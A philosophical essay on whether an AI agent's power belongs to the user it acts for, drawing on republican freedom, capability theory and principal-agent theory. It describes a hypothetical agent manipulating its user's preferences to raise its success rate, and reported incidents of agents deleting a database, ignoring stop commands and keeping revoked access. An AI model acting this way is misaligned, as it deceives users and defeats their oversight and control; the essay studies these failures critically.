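Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, point out that a voter can make a difference if a different vote would have led to a different outcome, but that philosophers interpret such "would have" statements in several ways. They suggest that, on the more plausible interpretation, these statements trace causal connections. For Ana, that means asking what the AI agent would do if her wish changed and her commute stayed the same. A record of correct guesses doesn't show this if everyone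 in it followed the usual pattern. One would need to see what the agent does for people who depart from that pattern.

When Ana's wish is a cause of the result, the reply defeats the claim that she was merely lucky. It doesn't show that she can use her wishes like instructions, because people can't usually make themselves want something by deciding to. But they can think about what they want. If Ana spends an evening weighing her garden against her commute and concludes that she would rather leave, a delegate that reads her perfectly will change course. She has done something that changed the result, even though she told nobody. Barry's phrase "without trying" is misleading here, because with such a delegate, making up her mind counts as trying.

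A perfect reader would also have to know which of Ana's wishes to act on. Ana may badly want to leave on the night the boiler breaks, but be glad by morning that nobody arranged it. Pettit points out that people's preferences also depend on what other people want. Ana might prefer to stay if the decision affected only her, but want her flatmate's wishes to prevail if the flatmate needed the money. A delegate that acted only on the first preference would not be doing what she would have chosen.

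### When the delegate shapes the preference

Suppose an AI agent can only ever win Ana compensation for losing her flat, and it sends her gloomy messages about the flat until she wants to leave. She gets what she wants, but content-independence rules this out as power, just as it does when a jailer teaches a prisoner to like his cell. Ana would have lost her flat even if she had still wanted to stay.

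A subtler agent is harder to rule out. It pursues whichever result Ana wants as well as it can, and succeeds 60 percent of the time when she wants to stay and 95 percent of the time when she wants compensation. At first there is a 90 percent chance that she wants to stay, so its overall chance of success is about 64 percent (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95). Then it sends her reports about damp and listings for nicer flats until the chance that she wants to stay falls to 10 percent. Its success rate rises to about 92 percent, though it has become no better at negotiating. If its developer trained it to maximise the share of satisfied users, the training would reward these messages as much as it would reward better arguments.

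This agent would have argued for staying if she had still wanted that, so it passes the content-independence test to a fair degree. Barry's formula doesn't detect the problem either, because it starts from what people want, regardless of how they came to want it.

Lukes and Haglund make this complaint about Barry and Dowding. They point out that people may stop wanting what they believe they can't have, and that censorship or manipulation can also shape what they want. Their example is John Gaventa's study of Appalachian mining communities, where miners who had once fought the mine owners eventually acquiesced. If we judged by what the miners wanted by then, their acquiescence could look like success.

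Still, a delegate that never affected its principal's preferences would be a poor adviser. A good lawyer might tell Ana that the damp is dangerous, and this might make her want to leave. Two of Dowding's examples, which Lukes and Haglund discuss, help to distinguish such advice from manipulation. In one, a person opposes nuclear power because experts have wrongly told him that it is dangerous and expensive. In the other, people in Gary, Indiana, which depended on a polluting steelworks, may have thought they had to choose between clean air and jobs, although nationwide pollution controls could have given them both. Ana's wish to leave would be similarly suspect if the AI agent had exaggerated the damp, or had not mentioned that the landlord must repair it.

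The agent could also mislead Ana without saying anything false or hiding any option, by sending every true report about damp and hardly any about the garden. Lukes and Haglund leave open how to tell when a person's wants are really her own. It would be more useful to ask what the agent would have sent if staying had been easier to achieve than to ask what Ana would have wanted without the messages. If it would have sent pictures of the garden, then its odds of success determined what she came to want, and she had much less effective freedom than a success rate of 92 percent suggests. Asking what she would have wanted without the messages would not be enough, because she might have wanted to stay only out of ignorance.

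## Is a power yours if it depends on another's goodwill?

A delegate could read Ana's wishes correctly, do nothing to shape them, pursue whichever result she wanted, and still be free to stop at any time. Suppose a friend who is a lawyer handles her dispute with her landlord without charge. He will argue for staying or leaving, as she asks. But he has no obligation to continue, and if they fall out she will have to face the landlord alone. Ana gets what she prefers because she prefers it, but only while her friend is willing. Pettit calls this *favour-dependence*, and he thinks it falls short of freedom, as the contented prisoner's situation does.

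### The potentate

Pettit draws a parallel with the prisoner. Suppose someone is out of favour with powerful people, who constantly interfere in her affairs. If depending on others' favour didn't matter to freedom, she could become free by coming to like these people, or by ceasing to mind having to flatter them and hide things from them. Pettit thinks this clashes with our intuitions about when a person is free.

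The parallel is imperfect, because a prisoner who learns to like his cell still has only one option, while a successful flatterer can do things she couldn't do before. She has arguably gained some freedom, though by humiliating herself. Pettit answers that what she gained is too fragile to count, because her master could withdraw it on a whim and she could lose it by being careless.

Fragility can't be Pettit's whole objection, because in his main example the benefits may be secure. An oil-rich potentate decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He sets up generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises helicopters for public transport, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals in the world. Nobody has to use any of this, so his subjects also have content-independence. Pettit allows that the potentate will very probably continue,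 and agrees that his subjects are much better off than before. But he denies that they have the capability to live well, in the sense that matters for freedom, because their options depend on a man who is not bound to keep providing them.

In a variant of the example, the subjects can improve their prospects further by fawning on the potentate, his family and his favourites. Pettit expects most people to find this repellent. The subjects have reason to watch what they say even if the potentate never withdraws anything, a drawback that a list of their benefits would omit. Cohen thought that what matters is whether people have access to good things, however they got it. Pettit suspects that Cohen had overlooked cases like the potentate's.

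Someone who doesn't depend on favour in this way has what republicans call freedom as *non-domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. Interference here includes removing an option, making it more burdensome, threatening to do either, and misrepresenting the option. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire people for talking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. These employees are not free in the republican sense because they speak only with the employer's permission. This idea of freedom comes from the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave, who remained a slave however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit usually applies the idea to choices, but he extends it to any process by which people's preferences take effect,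 so it also covers a delegate that acts before Ana has asked for anything.

### Sen's three cases

Sen answered Pettit with three cases in *Reply* (2001) and returned to them in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In each, a woman with a disability cannot leave her house without help. In the first case, nobody helps her, so she stays indoors. In the second, volunteers always help her, so she can go out whenever she wants. In the third, she can also go out whenever she wants, because she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen leaves the servants' own freedom aside.

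Sen judges her freedom by whether she can actually go out, so his capability approach groups the second and third cases together and contrasts them with the first. A republican would say that she is free only in the third. Sen accepts that this view captures something his own misses, since her freedom is more robust if it doesn't depend on the volunteers' kindness. But he objects that republicans put the woman who is stuck at home and the woman with willing helpers "in the same box of non-freedom". They would then have to say that a supportive society makes no difference to a disabled person's freedom, which Sen thinks would be a huge gap in a theory of justice.

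Sen makes the same point about schools. Parents who can't set up a school themselves may depend on local politics to get one, but if it opens, their children are freer to get an education than children in a region without schools. He also credits the Mughal emperor Akbar, who resembles Pettit's potentate, with giving most of his subjects effective freedom when he legalised the practice of any religion, although they could not have stopped him from doing the opposite. Sen thinks the two views conflict only if we allow just one idea of freedom.

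Pettit recognises the difference between having help and having none. He says that the potentate's subjects are much better off, and would presumably say the same of the woman with volunteers. He denies only that this is a gain in freedom. He also accepts that favour-independence comes in degrees, so a republican could say that a woman with a large and reliable group of volunteers is closer to being free than one who relies on a moody neighbour. But a woman with no help can't go out at all, so she doesn't depend on anyone's favour to do so. We therefore can't describe what she lacks in terms of degrees of favour-independence, and Sen's point about her still holds.

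His criticism is less convincing when he applies it to social security. In the 2009 version, the helpers in the second case may come from a social security system instead of volunteering. If the law entitles the woman to a helper, the helper isn't doing her a favour, and she can complain or sue if nobody turns up. Pettit wants welfare laws, partly so that others can't take advantage of people who lack resources. A republican can therefore say that a good social security system makes her freer. Whether it does in practice depends on how much discretion the officials have, because depending on an official who can cancel a helper without giving a reason may be worse for her than depending on a volunteer. *A Life of One's Own*, by De Wispelaere and Casassas, applies the republican view to disabled people's relations with the state as well as with other individuals.

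| Her help | Can she go out when she wants? | Who could stop this by changing their mind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | Nobody, as she has nothing to lose |
| Volunteers | Yes | The volunteers |
| A helper the law entitles her to | Yes | The legislature, or officials with wide discretion |
| Paid servants | Yes | No single servant, if she can hire another |

The economist and philosopher Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, tries to bring the two views closer together. He points out that Sen's cases look alike only because Sen considers a single ability, moving around. People also value self-respect. If the woman's self-respect requires her not to rely on volunteers, she can have both mobility and self-respect with the servants, but only mobility with the volunteers. Someone using the capability approach can then distinguish the second and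 third cases without borrowing republican ideas. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the approach, already lists the social bases of self-respect among the central human capabilities.

This narrows the gap, but it makes the harm of dependence vary with how people respond to it. A woman who feels comfortable with her volunteers would lose nothing by relying on them. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without knowing or minding it. His favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald lets her do almost anything she likes. She would be under his power even if she never resented it. Qizilbash could reply that the *social bases* of self-respect are facts about Nora's position, not her feelings. This reply works, but only by adding something very like non-domination to the list of capabilities.

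Nussbaum also doubts that independence should be the aim for everyone. Qizilbash reports her view that some people will depend on others throughout their lives, and that a theory of justice must also consider their carers, for whom the burden can be crushing. She adds that talk of a person's need for care sometimes hides the fact that better-designed public spaces would let them manage on their own. Pettit worries more that someone who desperately needs a particular helper won't complain about petty interference. Both concerns are reasonable, and both give Sen's woman a reason to want a ramp as well as a helper.

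### Who makes the servants obey?

The servants in the third case must obey, but someone has to enforce that duty. If they refuse, the woman can stop their wages or take them to court. The court's judgment is useful only if bailiffs enforce it, and the bailiffs could refuse too. If depending on other people's compliance always cancels a person's power, nobody has any power through a delegate, and hardly anybody has any power at all.

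The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson have raised an objection of this kind against republicans. If everyone else decided to encroach on you, they would presumably succeed, so it seems that everyone else already dominates you and that no law could change this.

Pettit replies by separating two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* somebody to interfere with you now, as it is for Torvald. Or it may be possible *that* somebody will come to have this power, for example if many people who have never met join forces. Only the first is domination, because only then does somebody have the power. A group can have it too. When you walk into a café full of hostile racists, they dominate you if each of them knows that the others would back him up in throwing you out. If they don't know that they could rely on one another, then on Pettit's account they don't yet dominate you.

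This blocks the conclusion that everyone is always dominated, though the boundary is not sharp. Three servants in one household talk every day and could easily agree to leave their employer stuck upstairs, whereas millions of law-abiding citizens could hardly do anything similar without a great deal of organisation.

Pettit thinks people are independent enough if they are secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test. They don't need absolute protection, because some interference is too trivial to matter, and social norms or the prospect of disapproval can restrain the powerful where the law does not. On this view, the woman with servants depends on other people, but she doesn't need to placate any particular one of them. If a servant is rude or refuses to come, she can replace him, and he loses his wages.

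Pettit admitted in 2001 that the degree of dependence the test should accept is a matter of "judgement or stipulation". Ana can speak frankly to her lawyer in a city with hundreds of them, but in a town where the only lawyer plays golf with her landlord, she might have good reason to be deferential even though he has signed a contract. The attentive tenants' office from the earlier cases could pass or fail the test, depending on how it is run. If the city's rules oblige it to take up every tenant's case and pursue what the tenant wants, Ana has a claim on it. If its director takes only the cases he finds sympathetic, she depends on his goodwill.

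### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He was writing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. He wrote that "The pets of kind owners are still pets", so he thinks the many people who worry about superintelligence and concentrate on making it friendly to humanity are asking the wrong question.

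The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets Sparrow's argument out in numbered premises. In slightly condensed form, they are:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

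"Arbitrarily" means without any control by the people affected. Sparrow defends the fourth premise against the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for us. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. An AI might instead consult us and then carry out what we decided, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens, who can ultimately overthrow it if it fails to. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would listen only as long as it wanted to.

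Sparrow's argument is hardest to sustain for an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm us. He holds that we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us *if* it wanted to. But he also says that we would be subject to its whims, and an AI whose good intentions could never change has no such whims. Sparrow concedes that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He would accept an AI that *could not* act against our interests, but doubts that we could build one, or that something with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. He also warns that if we permanently fixed its idea of our interests, we might choose the wrong one.

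Sparrow takes from other writers the claim that people could not restrain a superintelligence, which he calls an "article of faith" in their work. If people could keep effective checks on very capable AI, his fourth premise would be false. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why such checks would be hard to keep. Independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can understand what the banks do and occasionally change their mandates. People can reform an institution that dominates them, but if the domination comes from a gap in ability, there is nothing obvious to reform. A formal right to override the AI wouldn't help people who couldn't exercise that right in practice.

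People could also become more dependent on an AI's goodwill long before anything like a superintelligence exists. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and an AI as bargaining over what they produce together, and calculates how aligned the AI must be for both sides to gain. The required alignment never falls, and can rise, as the AI becomes more independent of people, gains bargaining power, or makes conflict more harmful to them. If the AI doesn't care about people at all and has strong bargaining power, what they get from the agreement falls below the model's baseline, even if the AI depends on them completely.

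Luck begins his reply to Sparrow by comparing a friendly AI to God. If God exists, he can interfere in our choices, and we can neither control nor overthrow him. Luck argues that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God at least as well as to a friendly AI, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also want God not to exist. He expects people who hope that God exists to reject one of the premises instead, and he suggests rejecting the first.

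Luck thinks we should want *optimal* freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which people become decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them attack, while an AI able to act against those interests would stop them. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better, even though that AI dominates us. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children because removing it would damage the care children receive and their intimacy with their parents.

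Luck grants that domination by the right kind of agent would reduce our freedom, but denies that the loss must be bad. If a benevolent AI ran Ana's life well, he could therefore say that she should be glad of it, but he has given no reason to call the AI's power hers.

His argument also has weak points. The comparison with God won't persuade people who accept that they shouldn't want God to exist. The story about the aliens shows that it can be good for somebody to stop us, but republicans already accept this, since they approve of laws against assault. The story supports unchecked power only because Luck stipulates that nobody who could check the AI would use the check well. And as Luck acknowledges, children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

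The larger difficulty is that Luck's AI interferes only when it is right to do so, and people who can't check an AI can't correct it if it turns out to behave differently. Luck is not confident that a real superintelligence would be like the one he describes. He may be right that we should welcome a perfect guardian if we found one, but that gives us little reason to build an AI that might not be one.

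### Whose goodwill does a user depend on?

Ana's AI agent could fail her even without being a superintelligence, because of the model's dispositions, a decision by the company that provides it, or an order from the state.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have argued that algorithms have no will, and so cannot dominate anyone. This is plausible for Ana's form-filling program, but less obviously true of an AI agent that reads the landlord's replies and works out what to do next. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He was discussing people and groups, but the definition seems to fit Ana's AI agent too. But he also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, which is harder to establish for a language model.

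The user relies on the model to behave well. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested whether models do so by having them recommend products to users whose inboxes and profiles they could read. The models chose from a fixed pool of 200 options at widely varying prices. The study found that an AI agent can become misaligned even when instructed to act in the user's best interest. A user who has given such an agent access to her inbox can hide little from it. On Pettit's account, misrepresenting an option is also a form of interference, so an AI agent that politely but wrongly told Ana that her landlord would never let her stay would be interfering in her choice.

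A model can also reliably follow someone else's instructions instead of the user's. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. The paper treats the AI as only the means, and argues that whether the people who wrote the rules are coercing the user depends partly on background conditions. These presumably include whether she can easily get her shopping done another way. If one provider decided that its AI agents would no longer argue with landlords, Ana could switch to another, but if every provider did the same, they would take away an option she had come to rely on.

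Users may already adjust their behaviour to companies' power even when no company has interfered with them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't reveal the surprise. He is cautious because he can't control what the advertising system does with his searches. Pettit gave a similar example of favour-dependence, in which someone manages to avoid a master's notice.

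Better alignment would not remove this dependence if it only made the AI more faithful to its provider. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people would be at the mercy of a misaligned artificial general intelligence powerful enough to dominate humanity, but that if the system did what its controllers wanted, everyone else would be at their mercy. According to the paper, probably no human can be trusted with so much power. On a much smaller scale, Ana is little more independent if her model never deceives her on its own initiative but would do so if the company told it to.

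The law could forbid providers to favour landlords or to cut off a user in the middle of a dispute, and it could let her sue if they did. They would then owe her the service. Hamilton doubts that states can currently hold technology companies to account, because the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than regulators can respond. He was writing about social media and advertising, but both difficulties could also arise with AI agents.

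A state strong enough to protect Ana from the provider could also order the provider to turn tenants away. Pettit regards this as an old problem for republicans, who want the state to prevent domination but must also stop it from dominating people itself. If the city ran the only AI agent that tenants could legally use, Ana would no longer depend on a company's goodwill, but she would depend on the city's unless she and her fellow citizens could hold the city to account.

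## Does being able to revoke, override or leave make a delegate's power yours?

On one view, a delegate's power is Ana's because she can end the delegate's mandate, reverse its decisions or go elsewhere. These options make her less dependent on the delegate's goodwill. If the delegate is her lawyer, she *revokes* his mandate by telling him to stop acting for her, *overrides* him by withdrawing one of his offers but keeping him on, and *exits* by taking her case to another firm.

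A lenient version of the view requires only one of these abilities, and a strict version requires all three. The difference matters because revocation prevents further acts, override deals with acts already done, and exit lets Ana turn to another delegate. Even under the strict version, she needn't choose the arguments or watch the lawyer work, as long as she could step in.

### Control by someone who never steps in

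Pettit's idea of virtual control explains how a power that Ana never uses could still matter. He describes several ways in which a person's preference can control those who act for her. They may follow her current or earlier instructions. They may guess what she wants, knowing that she would dismiss them for guessing badly. Or they may serve somebody with similar preferences, under an arrangement that she accepts only because it gets her what she wants. She would have the arrangement changed if it stopped doing so.

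Suppose Ana's lawyer handles her affairs for two years and she never corrects him. His training and habits explain why he wrote each letter as he did, while her power to dismiss him explains why he would return to serving her wishes if he strayed. Hindriks (2021) explains in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* that Pettit makes a similar distinction for institutions, where rules explain why a regular pattern of behaviour persists and self-interest explains why it is resilient.

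Virtual control therefore depends on what would happen if the lawyer strayed. Ana would have to notice, be able to step in, and succeed if she did. Two years of good results don't show that she could do this, just as a drive along an empty, level road doesn't show that the brakes work.

### Ending the mandate

Once Ana dismisses her lawyer, he should stop making offers in her name, but the offer her landlord accepted yesterday still stands. An AI agent can be harder to dismiss. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancelling a task or withdrawing a credential does not necessarily stop work the agent has already passed on.

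An AI system can also keep access to material after the owner withdraws permission. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system failed somebody who used or encountered it. In one, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private, because it still had stored copies.

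Ending an agent's mandate is also different from switching it off. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) notes that a customer may be able to end the agent's mandate while the vendor can stop it running. If Ana revokes the mandate and the software carries on, she needs the vendor's help to stop it.

Even when revocation works perfectly, it leaves Ana without a delegate. If she has to answer her landlord by Friday, dismissing a mediocre lawyer on Thursday may hurt her more than keeping him. She would be in a stronger position if she could replace him.

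### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1980) revisited his 1970 book of the same name, about what people do when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave (*exit*) or complain and try to change it (*voice*). He had assumed that people usually lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyal. He now saw that leaving can be expensive even without loyalty. For example, a firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier what it needs would have to do so again with a new one.

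Ana's AI agent has read two years of her letters and learned about the damp. Suppose moving to a rival and teaching it all this would take work she values at 300 euros. Her agent could then serve her up to 300 euros worse than the rival would, and she would still gain nothing by leaving. Her right to leave at any time protects her only against larger losses.

Ana also needs a better agent to switch to. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who switch between equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. If every available agent pushes tenants towards quick buyouts, Ana can keep switching without changing how any of them behaves.

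A supplier learns more from a complaint than from a customer's departure. Hirschman contrasted the detail in a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". A provider that loses Ana's subscription can't tell whether she disliked the price or the letters. Hirschman thought voice was especially useful when neither side knew exactly what a good service would be. Someone with vague symptoms, for example, would do better to help the family doctor work out the problem than to leave at the first disappointment. Ana is in a similar position while she is undecided about the flat. If she objects to a draft in which she offers to move out, she informs the delegate and may discover that she wants to stay.

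Complaining usually takes time and effort, and a large company can easily ignore one user. Hirschman found that people are more willing to complain when they think the public interest is at stake. Customers stop buying a food product that starts to taste worse, but they protest if it endangers health. Users might therefore organise against an agent that favours landlords, though probably not against one that writes clumsy emails. A provider also has more reason to listen if its users could leave.

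### A hundred acts

Suppose Ana's AI agent performs 100 acts during her dispute, such as sending emails, making offers and filing forms, and 10 of them are not in line with her wishes. The terms of service let her reverse any act, so she has the right to reverse all 10. But she notices only 6, and by then 2 of those can't be undone because the landlord has already acted on them, so she can effectively override only 4.

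If she reverses those 4, 94 of the 100 acts end up as she wants. Her override accounts for only 4 of the 94, since the agent got the other 90 right by itself. But she also had some virtual control over those 90, because if one of them had gone wrong, she would have had about a 40 percent chance of putting it right. This assumes that it would have been as easy to notice and undo as the acts that did go wrong. An agent that went wrong only once in 100 acts, but always in a way she couldn't detect, would give her better results but no virtual control.

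*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, helps explain the gap between having the right to override and being able to do it. It lists permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation as what overseers need to act. It separately covers whether intervening is feasible, given the effort, cost and time available. Ana's terms of service give her only the permission. The invented figures below show how her ability to override could shrink while her right to do so stayed the same.

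| Ana's situation | Departures she notices | Those she can still undo | Those worth undoing at the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The agent sends a week's letters in one night | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent can sign binding agreements | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| She can't follow the legal language | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| She can cancel an act only by moving to another provider | 6 | 4 | 1 |

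Several of these problems can occur together. If Ana can't follow the letters and the agent sends them all overnight, she might notice three departures but be able to undo only one.

Counting acts also leaves out how much each one matters. The 4 that Ana reverses could be badly worded emails, and one of the other 6 could be an agreement to give up her flat. She might then prefer an agent that made 20 small mistakes but could never sign anything without her.

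### What users can stop and undo in practice

People who can override a delegate may fail to do so because they don't notice its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a fault that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and could test and edit the code as much as they liked. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

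Ana's figure of 4 out of 10 is therefore close to what these people managed, even though they could still undo everything. The researchers planted the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents make them. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but careful checking also takes some of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

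Better programmers caught more faults, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

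In 60 of the reported incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those, the AI was working largely by itself. One coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

In another 42 cases, somebody tried and failed to stop the system or get a human to take over. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw keep deleting emails from her inbox despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200. She knew what was happening, had the right to stop it and probably understood such systems better than most users, so her main problem was that the stop commands did not work.

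Wang and colleagues also counted 42 incidents in which people couldn't get an adequate repair afterwards. In one incident, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore her place. An incident can belong to more than one of these groups, and the figures don't measure how common such failures are, because people rarely report cases where a stop button worked.

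Users often could only let the system run or switch off a whole feature. They could type a prohibition into their instructions, but Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may weigh it against its other instructions instead of treating it as a fixed limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping some human control because the risks to people grow as they give up more of it. They are most concerned about agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, which could let them override human control.

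*Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that users authorize an AI agent explicitly and for a particular task, and be able to revoke that authorization without closing the underlying account. Revocation should also stop pending actions. The agent would keep a log and ask for extra confirmation before risky steps. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that users should be able to reach the controls quickly, without having to remember what the system was doing before, and to undo their own interventions. Because agents may pass work to other agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that permissions be cancelled automatically along the whole chain if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or it behaves suspiciously.

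Authorization could also be open to renegotiation. *Self++* calls this *negotiability*, meaning users can endorse, contest or override what the AI does. In one example, an air traffic manager reviews routes an AI has drafted and can reverse any clearance before it goes out.

Approving acts in advance avoids the problem of undoing them later, but if Ana had to approve all 100, she would save little time and might stop reading them. Wang and colleagues warn that a checkpoint can easily become a rubber stamp. It would be more practical for the agent to ask for approval only when an act is hard to reverse. If there are 5 such acts, Ana can read those messages carefully and leave the other 95 to the agent. But the agent, or the software around it, has to recognise which 5 they are.

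### Ulysses and the irrevocable trust

Some people delegate so that they can't change their minds. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they keep rowing. He hears the song and survives because he wanted to do both and could not revoke his order.

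Ulysses has no power over the crew while he begs during the song, since they won't do what he now wants. But he used his power when he gave the order, and he could have told them to block his ears too. Once the ship is out of earshot, he can command them again. If a delegate's acts counted as an exercise of the principal's power only while she could revoke them, nobody could exercise power by giving an order that they would be unable to revoke for a time.

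A person who sets up an irrevocable trust may never regain control of the property. Suppose a woman transfers her house to a trustee for the benefit of her children, on terms that don't let her take it back. When the trustee manages the house, he carries out her decision. But if she later quarrels with her son and wants to leave him out, her new wish has no effect. She used her power over the house to give it away, so she no longer has that power.

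Binding commitments also remove the protection of being able to revoke a delegate's power, so something else has to keep the delegate to the mandate. While Ulysses is tied up, his crew could row to the nearest port and sell him, and he relies on their loyalty not to. The children in the trust can ask a court to enforce its terms.

Sen's unconscious patient can't revoke her doctors' authority, yet they still follow her wishes. So effective freedom doesn't require the power to revoke, as long as the delegate follows the principal's wishes. That power matters most when the delegate fails to follow them.

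Ana could bind herself by telling her AI agent to refuse any buyout below three months' rent, even if she later panics and orders it to accept. If her landlord knows that she can't give in, he has less reason to hold out for a lower price. But she might lose her job and urgently need two months' rent, and the agent may not be able to distinguish this from panic. As a compromise, any change to her instructions could take effect after a day. Many panics would pass by then, and she could still change her mind for a good reason. But her bargaining position would be weaker than if she couldn't change the instructions at all, since the landlord could wait a day too.

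### Stopping a delegate without steering it

An essay on Pettit's theory of democracy, published by IEET, describes a man who stands in the road and waves his arms. He can distract drivers and change how they drive, but he can't direct the traffic unless they recognise his signals as authoritative. A principal who can only stop her delegate is in much the same position.

Suppose Ana would get one month's rent if she negotiated alone. Her AI agent could win her four months' rent, but it prioritizes closing cases quickly and brings her an offer of one and a half. She can reject the offer and dismiss the agent, but then she can expect only one month's rent, so she accepts. Her power to stop the agent ensures she does no worse than she would have alone, but it doesn't enable her to get the other two and a half months' rent the agent could have won. If she wants to stay and the agent negotiates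 only buyouts, stopping it won't enable her to do so either.

Setting permissions in advance has a similar limit. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that works over many steps, where people decide which functions are available to it and the system chooses which to use, when and how. Ana can forbid her agent to sign agreements or contact her employer, which prevents some bad outcomes but doesn't make the agent argue for the result she prefers.

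The power to stop a delegate can become a way to steer it if the delegate wants to keep the job and can learn from being refused. A lawyer whose client has rejected three buyouts will probably realise that she wants to stay, and he has a reason to act on this if he wants her to keep paying him. An AI agent may have no such reason, and its provider might hardly notice the loss of one subscriber. It would help Ana more if the agent accepted a new instruction, such as to stop discussing compensation and ask for repairs. Otherwise she has to keep rejecting offers until it brings her one she likes, and her lease may run out first.

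## How much power is lost when a delegate knows more than you do?

People often delegate because someone else knows more than they do, but that also makes it hard for them to judge how well the delegate is serving them. If Ana knew as much about tenancy law as her lawyer does, she could easily tell which offers to reject, but she would hardly need him. *Principal-agent theory*, which economists developed and political scientists also use, is about what a principal can still get from a delegate with different aims and better information.

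### Two conditions that cause trouble together

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) introduces the theory with a standard example, car insurance. A fully insured driver may become careless, which is a problem because the driver's interests conflict with the insurer's and the insurer can't fully observe how the driver behaves. This would not happen if drivers were equally careful whoever paid for the damage, and it wouldn't matter much if the insurer could see every careless act and refuse to pay for it.

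Ana's lawyer might want to close her case quickly because he has forty others. If she could see everything he saw and did, she could tell him when to keep working on it, but she wouldn't need to see any of that if he wanted exactly what she wants.

Economists distinguish two things that she can't see. *Hidden information* is what the delegate knows but she doesn't, such as how strong her case is or how good he is at his job. It can cause *adverse selection*, in which the delegates most eager for the work are the ones she should avoid. *Hidden action* is what he does out of her sight, such as signing off a letter without reading the lease. Economists call the carelessness this permits *moral hazard*.

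*Agency slack* is the room a delegate has to depart from what the principal wants without being noticed or corrected, and *agency loss* is what the principal loses when the delegate uses that room. A conscientious lawyer with a client who knows little about the law has plenty of slack but may cause no loss. The client still depends on the lawyer's goodwill, as Pettit would point out.

### Four remedies and what they cost

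Kiewiet and McCubbins, who studied how the United States Congress delegates, thought that delegation always involves some agency loss and that reducing this loss takes resources. *Kiewiet and McCubbins the logic of delegation*, on adambrown.info, lists the remedies they discussed. A principal can screen delegates and design their contracts before delegating, then monitor them and set up institutional checks afterwards.

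Selection takes time. Ana can ask for references, but the lawyer decides which former clients she hears from.

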